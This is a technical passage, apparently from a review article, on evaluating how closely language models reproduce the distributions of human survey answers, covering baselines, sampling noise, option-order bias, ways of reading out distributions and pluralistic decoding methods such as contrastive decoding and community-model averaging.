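One remedy is to build the uniform baseline into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, define

S = 100 × ( 1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U) ),

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one. A perfect match scores 100 and the uniform answer scores 0. On the education question, the swapped model would get 48 and the always-top model −22. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average of TV(P, U) over all the questions in a dataset, because the formula breaks down on a question where people really do split evenly. Ten of the 45 models they tested scored below zero, so a user would have done better, on average, to ignore the model and assume that every answer was equally popular.

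A baseline that always gives the group's most common answer is as easy to compute as the uniform one. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports both for a benchmark of three datasets, with an average total variation of 0.363 for the uniform answer and 0.712 for the most common answer. The second figure is probably a good deal too high. Total variation for that baseline is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, so 0.712 would mean an average share of only 29 per cent. A four-option question whose most common answer has that share is at most 0.12 from uniform, well below the reported average of 0.363, and two of the three datasets have no more than five options per question.

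A high score should be compared with a baseline, because it can come from how the group's answers are distributed. In their 2025 study, Liu and colleagues were surprised at how closely DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia, and suggested that it might have picked up indirect signals about the country from regional media or texts in other languages. In their 2026 study, they found a simpler explanation. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any model that spreads its own answers widely will come close to them. The researchers asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which had seen almost no Mongolian text, to give a percentage for each option, in a prompt that named no country. Of the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, Mongolia was the second closest to these percentages, just behind the United States.

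| Alignment score | Uniform answer | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gap closed | Llama 3.1 70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% | 0.906 | 53% |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% | 0.875 | 9% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% | 0.772 | 9% |

*Scores from the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. "Gap closed" is the model's gain over the uniform answer, as a share of the largest possible gain.*

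The uniform answer scores 0.863 for Mongolia, only 0.025 below OLMo. For the United States, OLMo scores 0.092 above the uniform answer. Llama scores 0.875 for Mongolia and 0.772 for Myanmar, so it seems to match Mongolia far better, but measured from the uniform baseline it does equally badly on both. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that OLMo's answers are close to those of Mongolians, but its score isn't evidence that they are.

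The same explanation may apply to many published rankings. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to lower-income Americans, and thought this might reflect who writes on the internet. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then re-examined surveys from earlier work. Models consistently seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform, regardless of the models' training data. Researchers should check how the uniform answer ranks the same groups before explaining why a model favours one of them.

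### Telling one group from another

A model can beat the uniform baseline without distinguishing between groups. In the invented Sunday-closing poll from the first section, a model that gives the combined distribution of groups A and B, whichever group the prompt names, has a total variation of 0.325 from each group, compared with 0.367 for the uniform answer.

To test for this, researchers can compare each answer with those of other groups as well as the group named in the prompt. When the prompt names group A, the model's answer should be closer to A's real distribution than to B's, and the reverse when it names B. In a test of this kind, Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model how someone from China or Russia would respond, and its answers became most similar to those of the named country. When they asked in Russian without naming a country, the answers stayed closest to those of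 the United States, Canada and some European countries.

But a model can pass by exaggerating. One Pew question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians chose "morally unacceptable". The model gave that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default, and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. As a Russian, it chose "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent of the time, though 42.1 per cent of Russians did. Asking it to answer as a Russian greatly increased its disapproval, even though Russians and Americans disapproved at about the same rate.

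A distance therefore means little unless it is reported with the uniform baseline, a majority-answer score and a test of whether the model separates one group from another. Each detects a failure that the others can miss. The baseline detects the Mongolia effect, the majority-answer score detects the swapped model, and the separation test detects a model that gives everyone the national average.

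Where survey data exist for the same question in other places, the average of all the groups is a harder baseline to beat than a uniform distribution. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with the average distribution across countries in the World Values Survey. For most countries, including Mongolia, the world average was closer to the country's answers than the model's answers were. Santurkar and colleagues found something similar within the United States, where even the least typical of their 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models they tested.

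### Noise in the survey itself

The target distribution is an estimate, so even a model that knew the group's true opinions would not get a distance of zero. If n people are drawn at random from a group with true shares p(i), the expected total variation between their answers and the truth is roughly

½ Σ √( 2 p(i) (1 − p(i)) / (πn) ).

For the education question, this is about 0.57/√n. With 1,000 respondents it is 0.02, which is small compared with the uniform model's error of 0.38. With 50 respondents it is 0.08, about a fifth of that error.

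Researchers can easily end up with groups of only 50 people. The polls behind OpinionQA had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, so a group that makes up 2 per cent of the smallest poll has about 50 members. Two groups of 50 with identical opinions would differ by about 0.11 on average, purely by chance. Choosing questions because groups disagree on them, as several benchmarks do, tends to select some of these chance differences. Hu and colleagues limited their tests on specific groups to five large surveys and to one attribute at a time. They wanted to test combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, but their datasets had too few participants.

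Sampling error also affects estimates of the model's answers. Some researchers ask a model for a string of sample answers and count how often each answer letter appears. Meister and colleagues, who used strings of 30, calculated that drawing 30 answers from the group's true distribution would produce an average error of 0.115. A model that sampled from exactly that distribution could therefore still show about a third as much error as the uniform answer.

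Surveying more people doesn't remove every error. Santurkar and colleagues note that people on Pew's panel have sometimes given the answer they thought was socially acceptable. Opinions also change, and the oldest polls in OpinionQA date from 2017.

### Option order and wording

Surveyors have long known that the order of the options affects people's answers. It affects models too, but in a different way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the answers to each census question in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when the list was long, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often on average. They defined A-bias as the gap from that ideal:

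A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1/k, for a question with k options.

All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, meaning they favoured the answer labelled "A", and models with up to a few billion parameters often chose it almost regardless of what it stood for. GPT-2, for example, would seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which sex the researchers listed first. The models favoured the letter itself, even when the researchers moved it to another position, whereas people tend to favour the option at the top of a list. The newest models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the bias may be smaller in current ones.

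Averaging a model's answers over all the orders removes this bias, but it left the base models' answers close to uniform on nearly every question. Americans split almost evenly on the census question about sex, while nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models didn't reproduce this difference. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

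Two of the studies behind the main datasets seem to contradict this. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options and found that their main conclusions held. But those conclusions were about which groups a model was closest to, and such a ranking can stay the same while the underlying percentages shift, especially if it depends partly on which groups' answers are spread most evenly across the options. From their description, the check by Durmus and colleagues also left each option with its original letter, so it could detect a preference for a position but not for the letter "A".

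Shuffling isn't always the right remedy either. When options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", Pew keeps them in order because the order helps people read the scale. In one GlobalOpinionQA prompt that Durmus and colleagues print, the scale runs from 0 to 10, but "very important", the top of the scale, is listed third, between 1 and 2. This doesn't affect a Jensen-Shannon distance, but anyone computing a Wasserstein distance would need to restore the order first.

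Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Turkey would answer a question about statements calling for violent protest, the model's answer was that the government should be able to prevent them, but when the same question was in Turkish, its answer was that people should be free to make them. In that study, translating the questions did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak the language. Liu and colleagues tested eight models in 2025, having them write out percentages, and found that translation usually helped. Using Chinese instead of English raised the average alignment score for China from 0.812 to 0.837, a gain as large as OLMo's entire advantage over the uniform answer for Mongolia.

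Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of telling a model which group to represent: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever phrasing gave the best match. This shows what a model could do with an ideal prompt, but it overstates how closely the model would match the group in practice, because choosing the best phrasing requires knowing the group's real answers.

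### Why scores from different studies don't line up

Two papers that report a score on OpinionQA can have used mostly different questions. Santurkar and colleagues used all 1,498 questions for their general results, but only 500 highly contentious ones and 22 groups to test whether prompts could steer a model. Meister and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from those 500 and kept six groups. They also cut GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions to 100 on which countries disagree strongly. Each selection changes how evenly people's answers are spread, which changes the uniform baseline's score.

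Studies also differ in how they treat people who decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and rescale the remaining shares to sum to 1. Durmus and colleagues keep "don't know" as an option for many questions, so a model that never chooses that option scores lower.

Changing the temperature alone can make a model seem to have improved. Jo measured the average Wasserstein distance between OpinionQA answers and those of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Choosing the single best temperature for the whole dataset reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, and choosing one for each question reduced it to 0.11. Neither change altered the model's ranking of the options, so the model had learned nothing new about public opinion. Choosing a temperature for each question also requires the real answers to that question, which don't exist for questions pollsters haven't yet asked.

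A new method that scores 0.17 may therefore be no better than an old one that scored 0.22. To show an improvement, researchers have to test both on the same questions and groups, with the same prompts and option orders, and choose the old method's temperature as carefully as the new one's.

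## Three ways to read a distribution out of a model

Every measure in the previous section compares a group's answers with a distribution from the model. Researchers obtain that distribution in three ways, and the same model can score better or worse than the uniform baseline depending on which one they use.

### The readouts step by step

One way is to use next-token probabilities, as in the Sunday example. The researcher takes the model's probabilities for the option labels and rescales them to sum to 1. This takes only one pass through the model, but the researcher needs access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

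A researcher can estimate the distribution by sampling answers from the model and counting them. One version asks the question in a few hundred separate calls. If the model replies with a single letter, each call is a draw from the next-token probabilities, so the share of each letter converges on its probability. The other version asks for 30 answers in one call, written as a string that might begin ABBBAAB. Each letter can depend on the ones before it, so the string may not resemble the answers from 30 separate calls.

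To get stated percentages, the researcher asks the model to write out the shares, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". The model generates these numbers as ordinary text, so it can write "A: 25%" without having a 25 per cent chance of answering A.

Decoding methods act on next-token probabilities. Luo and colleagues' pluralistic decoding, for example, combines the model's predictions under several people's feedback into one distribution. A steering vector changes the internal activations from which the model computes those probabilities. It can change stated percentages too, since digits are also tokens, but a vector that makes the model answer "agree" more often doesn't necessarily make it write a higher percentage for "agree". Stated percentages are mainly an alternative to these methods, and they need only a prompt.

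### The coin test and the leaderboard

Later work builds on a comparison by Meister and colleagues. They first told the model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's next-token probability for "H" should have equalled the probability in the prompt, but was often far from it. The match was much closer when the model wrote out a string of 30 flips or stated percentages.

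They then tested five models on their selections from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and on a new dataset about books. For the new dataset, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The groups were Democrats, Republicans, men and women. Each prompt named a group. One of the two prompt types also gave five of the group's real answer distributions, which usually helped.

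| | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Next-token probabilities | Next-token, fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

*Average total variation from the groups' real answers (lower is better), from Meister and colleagues. The uniform answer scores 0.363. Anthropic's service gave no access to next-token probabilities.*

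Stated percentages were the most accurate method for every model. Opus gave the most accurate percentages, but its strings were nearly the least accurate, with 44 per cent more error than its percentages. For GPT-3.5, the increase was only 9 per cent. Next-token probabilities were less accurate than a uniform distribution for all three models that provided them.

That conclusion depends partly on the dataset. On GlobalOpinionQA alone, next-token probabilities scored between 0.442 and 0.484, level with or slightly better than the uniform answer's 0.486. The book ratings are also noisy, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. By the formula in the previous section, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.16 from chance alone.

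Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's error and cut GPT-3.5's by a third, leaving both below the uniform baseline. For each dataset and type of prompt, the researchers chose the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the groups' real answers. The improvement shows that the original probabilities contained information about the groups, but extreme concentration on one or two options had hidden it. A developer without survey data couldn't fit the temperature this way, because they wouldn't have the real answers.

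Llama barely improved, and its score of 0.469 is odd. A very high temperature turns any distribution into the uniform one, which scores 0.363, so a full search over temperatures should have reached 0.363 or lower, unless some options had a recorded probability of exactly zero. This fit failed, but other temperatures might still have helped.

Crowd workers who estimated the same distributions for OpinionQA and the book ratings had an average error of 0.250. On the same data, the error was 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. The workers were not significantly better at guessing the answers of groups they belonged to. Meister and colleagues don't consider narrowly beating the workers a success, since nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about what others think.

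### Why describing works where sampling fails

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examines the cause more closely. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the shares, it switched to B. The model was responding only to the part of the instruction about which option should be more common.

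A higher temperature couldn't solve the problem because GPT-4o's logits were too far apart on some targets. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two logits, but GPT-4o's gap was sometimes more than 14. Reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 16.5, and the service allows no more than 2.

Asking for a list of 20 answers in one call brought the proportions close to the target, but the model was not sampling there either. It was laying out a pattern, with items in almost the same order in every list and coin flips tending to alternate between heads and tails. The string of 30 answers that Meister and colleagues used may therefore be more like stated percentages than separate calls.

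The researchers found the same gap on 100 OpinionQA questions. They wrote 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had GPT-4o answer every question once as each persona. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real ones. A single request for percentages, with no personas, came closer, at 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help, because each persona's answers hardly varied. In a test with 50 repeated calls, 57 per cent of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

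Missing information about public opinion doesn't explain this failure, because GPT-4o's stated percentages beat the pooled answers by 0.34 to 0.49 even on the 25 questions where those percentages were least accurate. Changing the option order and wording between calls lowered the pooled error from 0.46 to 0.36. Sensitivity to order and wording makes a single measurement unreliable, but here it helped by making the answers less repetitive. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved closer to the percentages each model stated.

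The gap persisted in five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each had to sample from five simple distributions, and the error was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 cases. When the models gave lists of 20 instead, the error was never above 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

Small models may not be able to state a distribution either. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the prompt said that a coin lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, the model gave heads a next-token probability of 68 per cent. It could usually name the type of distribution in a prompt, but for types outside the later training set, the percentages it wrote out were as wrong as its draws. Meister and colleagues left out smaller models because they often broke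 the required format. Llama 3 8B followed it less than half the time. A developer with a small open model may therefore be unable to get usable percentages by asking for them.

Arabi and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to sample properly. Their method draws a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer x the reward

r(x) = 2 ( q(x) − p(x) ),

where q(x) is the target share of that answer and p(x) is its share among the other answers in the group. If the target is 70 per cent A and 90 per cent of the other answers are A, another A earns −0.4 and a B earns +0.4.

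On test prompts that stated a country's answer distribution, or the colours in an urn, this training removed between 80 and 92 per cent of the error beyond sampling noise. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, it removed 56 to 69 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about two points. The method changes the model's weights, but training took no more than three hours on one graphics processor.

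### SimBench and newer models

SimBench, by Hu and colleagues, covers moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires as well as opinion surveys. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, which means its stated percentages were about two-fifths of the way from a uniform answer to a perfect match.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al.) found that instruction tuning moved models away from human distributions, yet in SimBench the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B scores 27.6 and its base version only 13.3. *Spectrum Tuning* used token probabilities for both versions, whereas SimBench uses stated percentages for instruction-tuned models and next-token probabilities for base models. This difference helps explain the apparent contradiction, because a tuned model can have worse next-token probabilities than its base version and still write better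 percentages.

Even with the more favourable readout, tuning helped on some questions and hurt on others. The difference depends on how evenly people's answers are spread, which normalised entropy measures:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) / ln N, for N options.

The disagreement measure is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when all options are equally popular. The Pew question on education spending has a value of about 0.74. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people nearly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, disappeared at around 0.8 and became a loss above that. Tuned models thus perform worst, relative to base models, on the divided questions that matter most for pluralism.

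Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 when it could write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, slightly lower than its score without reasoning. Naming a specific group lowered the scores of five leading models by 1.3 to 4.6 points, and the loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so these losses are probably larger than they would be on most other questions.

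Newer models still have the sampling problem. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on economic games and personality questions. General-purpose models tended to predict the average human response well but underestimate how much people differ. Most were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Models fine-tuned on records of human behaviour were the exception.

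*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that answers sampled from GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varied too little. In one experiment, all the simulated participants in the same condition gave the same answer. Too little variation also distorts effect sizes, which psychologists often calculate by dividing the difference between two conditions' averages by the spread within them. If a model halves the spread, the same difference looks twice as large. The general models' average error in effect size was between 1.25 and 3.90, compared with 0.22 for a model that Ye and colleagues trained to match human distributions.

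### What a user who sees one answer gets

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues use "behaviour" for a model's next-token probabilities and "knowledge" for the percentages it states. They asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country. The two readouts gave different most likely answers on 37 per cent of the questions.

When prompts named no country, the models' stated percentages were also spread more evenly across the answer options than people's answers were, while their next-token probabilities were far more concentrated. Average normalised entropy was 0.766 for the human answers, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the stated percentages, and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the next-token probabilities.

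Most of the advantage of stated percentages comes from this shape. The two readouts were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer. On a score that gives partial credit for neighbouring options, stated percentages got 0.77 to 0.81 and next-token probabilities got 0.75 to 0.81. So when the two disagree about the most common answer, there is little reason to trust the stated percentages more. A readout that is flatter than public opinion also scores misleadingly well where people's answers are spread evenly, as in Mongolia.

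Liu and colleagues proposed mixing the two:

D = w D_next + (1 − w) D_stated,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. To choose it, they minimise

L = TV(D, D_stated) + λ max( 0, max D(k) − D(t) ), with the inner maximum over all options k other than t,

where t is the likeliest answer under next-token probabilities. The first term keeps the mixture close to the stated percentages. The second is a penalty that applies only when some other option overtakes t, and λ sets its strength.

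Suppose a model's stated distribution is 50 per cent "agree", 20 per cent "neutral" and 30 per cent "disagree", but its next-token probabilities are 5, 5 and 90 per cent. With a weight of w = 0.2 on the next-token probabilities, the mixture is 41, 17 and 42 per cent. "Disagree" is now just ahead, as it is in the next-token probabilities, and the mixture keeps most of the stated distribution's shape. In practice, the same weight has to be used for a whole dataset, so the mixture doesn't get every question right.

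| | Same likeliest answer as next-token probabilities | Total variation from people |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 100%, by definition | 0.51 |
| Stated percentages | 71.6% | 0.288 |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 0.338 |

*Averages over six models and the three datasets of Meister and colleagues, with prompts that name a group. From Liu and colleagues; the 0.51 is calculated from their results.*

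The mixture is further from people's answers than the stated percentages are, but its top answer is usually the one the model actually gives, whether or not that answer is right. Its normalised entropy of 0.73 is also very close to the human value of 0.75 on these datasets. The stated percentages are better for estimating public opinion. The mixture is more useful for describing what a deployed model will answer, though it doesn't change those answers.

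"The model knows the distribution" therefore means only that the model can write percentages fairly close to a survey's when asked for them. It may not give each answer that often. In the example above, the model puts agreement at 50 per cent, but a thousand people who ask it to answer for the group won't see that figure. About 900 of them will read "disagree" at a temperature of 1, and all of them will if the software always picks the most likely token.

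Software can close this gap without any training. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for the percentages, then drawing from them with a random-number generator. A developer could then instruct the model to write a reply from the position drawn. Over many users, the positions would follow the stated percentages, including any mistakes in them. Each user would still read only one position, so the percentages themselves are more useful to someone who wants to know how opinion is divided.

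## Combining several perspectives while the model decodes

A developer who wants one distribution for a divided population can ask a model the same question once for each perspective and merge the predictions before sampling a token, without changing the model's weights. The choice of merging rule matters because the same predictions yield an evenly split population under one common rule and a moderate consensus under another.

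### Contrastive decoding

Pluralistic decoding, the rule that Luo and colleagues propose, adapts a method for improving generated text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran two models side by side, an "expert" with 13 billion parameters and an "amateur" with 125 million. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a token that appeals to the amateur is suspect. Each token's score is

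score(i) = ln p_expert(i) − ln p_amateur(i).

In their example, the expert assigns high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but it gets a much better score because the amateur assigns it a far lower probability.

Subtraction alone can also favour nonsense. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" gets the highest score because the expert gives it a probability of three in a billion and the amateur gives it a much lower one. Li and colleagues therefore discard every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the expert's most likely token. This cut-off also helps when both models give the right token a high probability. After "unic", both give "orn" about 99 per cent, so its score is close to zero and, without the cut-off, a bad continuation could score higher.

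*Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) contrasts this original form with an improved one by O'Brien and Lewis, which works on the logits z:

score(i) = (1 + β) z_expert(i) − β z_amateur(i).

The number β sets the strength of the contrast. According to *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), the factor 1 + β separates that strength from the overall scale of the logits. The two coefficients add up to 1, so when the models agree, as they do on "unicorn", the score leaves their shared prediction unchanged.

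Li and colleagues point out that the amateur can be the expert itself with part of the prompt withheld, instead of a smaller model. The score then measures how much the withheld text raises the probability of each token. Pluralistic decoding uses this version and withholds a person's comment from the amateur.

### Pluralistic decoding, term by term

Take a question x and a set of people A, each of whom has written a comment c(a). The model first answers with no comment, which gives p(i | x). It then answers once for each person with that person's comment in the prompt, which gives p(i | x, c(a)). For person a, the contrastive score of answer i is

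s(a, i) = (1 + α) ln p(i | x, c(a)) − α ln p(i | x).

Luo and colleagues set α to 0.2, following earlier work on answering questions from several documents. The score can also be written as ln p(i | x, c(a)) plus α times the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction with the comment to the prediction without it. If a comment doubles the probability of "agree", the extra term raises the weight of "agree" by a further 15 per cent, since 2 to the power 0.2 is about 1.15. This term is meant to strengthen predictions that depart from the model's default, so that minority views have more influence.

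The rule then weights each person's scores by the entropy of the prediction made with that person's comment, adds them up over everybody, and applies the softmax:

p(i | x, A) = softmax( Σ H(a) s(a, i) ), with H(a) = −Σ p(i | x, c(a)) ln p(i | x, c(a)).

Luo and colleagues use these weights because they want predictions with several plausible answers to count for more.

A developer needs access to the model's logits and has to run the model once per person for every token, plus once without a comment. Collecting the comments can be a greater burden than the computation, because each person has to comment on each question. For opinion surveys, Luo and colleagues used comments written by other language models.

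### The Sunday question again

In the invented poll on Sunday closing, the shares answering "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in group A, and 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 in group B. Suppose a comment from each group makes the model predict exactly that group's shares, so any error in the result comes from the merging.

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.375 for "agree", 0.25 for "neutral" and 0.375 for "disagree", which are the true shares for the two groups together. Averaging the log-probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is then rescaled so the shares sum to 1. Before rescaling, "agree" and "disagree" each get √(0.70 × 0.05), or about 0.187, while "neutral" stays at 0.25. After rescaling, the shares are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

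For the full rule, suppose the model without any comment gives each answer a probability of one third. The subtracted term is then the same for every answer and doesn't affect the result. Each group's entropy is 0.746, so both sets of log-probabilities get a weight of 0.746 × 1.2, or 0.895. The summed score is −3.00 for "agree" and "disagree" and −2.48 for "neutral". After the softmax, "agree" and "disagree" each have a probability of 0.27, and "neutral" has 0.46.

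| Merging rule | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Average of log-probabilities | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Pluralistic decoding, one person from each group | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Pluralistic decoding, three people from each group | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

*Merged predictions for the invented Sunday poll.*

Neither group favours "neutral", yet it ranks first under both rules that use logarithms. An average of probabilities gives the chance of each answer if you ask a person picked at random. Under the logarithmic rules, any one person can come close to vetoing an answer by giving it a very low probability. An answer with a probability of 0.90 for one person and 0.001 for another has an average of 0.45 but a geometric mean of only 0.03. "Neutral" ranks first because nobody rules it out, and the cautious answer Z came first in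 preference training for the same reason.

The last row of the table shows a separate problem. The entropy weights don't add up to 1, so they have the effect of a temperature equal to 1 divided by their sum. The sum is 1.49 with two people, which gives a temperature of 0.67, and 4.48 with six, which gives 0.22, although the extra people bring no new opinions. If all six came from group A, the rule would give "agree" a probability of 99.6 per cent, even though three in ten members of A don't agree. Measuring entropy in bits rather than with natural logarithms would also change the result, raising "neutral" from 0.46 to 0.51 in the two-person case. Dividing the weights by their sum would fix these problems, but "neutral" would still be the most likely answer, at 0.41.

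The entropy weights can also work against the people whom the contrast is supposed to help, because the more certain a group's prediction is, the less it counts. Suppose the comment from group A makes the model almost certain of "agree", with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while B's prediction stays the same. A's entropy falls to 0.11, and the merged probabilities become 0.11, 0.25 and 0.64. "Agree" therefore gets 0.11, whereas a plain average of the two predictions would have given it 0.515.

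The contrast could correct the drift towards the middle if the model's default answer were bland, since the rule penalises answers that are likely without a comment. At a strength of 0.2 it seldom would, because the model would have to give "neutral" a probability of about 74 per cent by default before the rule made the three answers equally likely.

Multiplying probabilities is still a reasonable way to pool separate pieces of evidence about one correct label, such as three lawyers' comments on whether a post breaks a particular law. The members of groups A and B, however, are not estimating a common fact, and the goal is to measure their disagreement.

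It is not entirely clear which simpler rule Luo and colleagues compare with their own. They describe it as a "simple mean of the logits", but the formula beside it averages probabilities. In the Sunday example, averaging logits would put "neutral" first, while averaging probabilities would put it last. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) has the same ambiguity. It presents its method as a variant of one that averages probabilities, but describes the method as aggregating log-probabilities.

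To convert predictions into survey shares, Luo and colleagues collect the probabilities of the answer options from the ten most likely tokens and apply a softmax to them. Taken literally, this applies the softmax to probabilities instead of logits, which flattens every prediction. Complete certainty about one of three options would become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 at a temperature of 1, and 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07 at the temperature of 0.4 they report using to simulate sampling.

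In early experiments, pluralistic decoding did not change the model's output much, so they also tried changing its internal activations.

### Six community models

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) averages probabilities, and gets its perspectives from other models instead of people. The researchers took a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned six copies, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news media and from Reddit, a discussion site. Each copy writes a comment on the survey question. The main model, whose weights never change, reads one comment at a time and gives its next-token probabilities d(k). The result is

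d = Σ w(k) d(k), with weights w(k) that add up to 1.

The weights are meant to be population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but in the experiments every community model had the same weight.

| | Llama 2 13B, base | Llama 2 13B, chat | davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.329 | 0.322 | 0.360 | 0.435 |
| Prompt naming the country and asking for diverse values | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.390 |
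| Comment from one selected community model | 0.295 | 0.352 | 0.345 | 0.418 |
| Six comments, averaged | 0.274 | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.316 |

*Average Jensen-Shannon distance from countries' answers in GlobalOpinionQA (lower is better), from* Modular Pluralism. *The davinci-002 model is a base model.*

The average of six comments came closest for all four models. The top row is a weak baseline because its prompts didn't name the country whose answers the model was supposed to match. Compared with the second row, whose prompts did name it, the distance was 14 to 19 per cent smaller.

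The community models were trained on news sites and Reddit forums centred on the United States, and the results reflect this. The researchers calculate that the improvement was largest for the United States, at 25.8 per cent, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3 per cent. For Nigeria, the base version of Llama 2 did better with the question alone (a distance of 0.274) than with the six comments (0.296). Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent, and adding an Asian one reduced it by 5.2 per cent for Japan and India. Community models therefore need no survey answers, but someone has to find text from the community to train them.

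A later attempt to repeat the work shows that the absolute scores mean little. Zhong and colleagues replaced the community models with six personas written for each question. They ran both methods with Llama 2 13B on the first 1,000 survey questions and got 0.38 for their own and 0.56 for Modular Pluralism. The 0.56 is about twice the score Feng and colleagues published for the same model, but it doesn't refute that score, because the two sets of questions differ and Zhong and colleagues use the terms distance and divergence interchangeably.

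### Groups built from population statistics

Six political outlooks are a crude map of a country, and each community model contributes only one comment. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, who work at Amazon, construct the groups from public statistics and write several opinions for each. Their method uses no survey answers at all. For each question and country, it works as follows:

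1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included.
2. The software lists every combination of the chosen attributes and multiplies the published shares to get each group's weight. This treats the attributes as independent, since few countries publish the combined figures.
3. It removes combinations with a weight of zero, and a language model then removes those it considers implausible.
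4. For each remaining group, a language model writes a short biography of a typical member and between one and three different opinions that such a person might hold.
5. The model under test reads one biography and one opinion at a time and gives its probabilities for the survey options.
6. The software averages the probabilities within each group, then across groups.

With n groups, m(g) opinions in group g and group weights w(g), the last step is

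P(i) = Σ w(g) × (1/m(g)) Σ P(g, j, i), with the inner sum over the opinions j in the group.

An average question in one country has 32 groups and 88 opinions, and the largest has 599 groups and 1,790 opinions. The full run over GlobalOpinionQA took 17 hours on one graphics processor, about the same as Modular Pluralism and 72 times as long as asking directly. Most of the opinions seem unnecessary, since keeping only the five with the greatest population weight still beat Modular Pluralism in most settings, and scores levelled off at 20 to 30 opinions.

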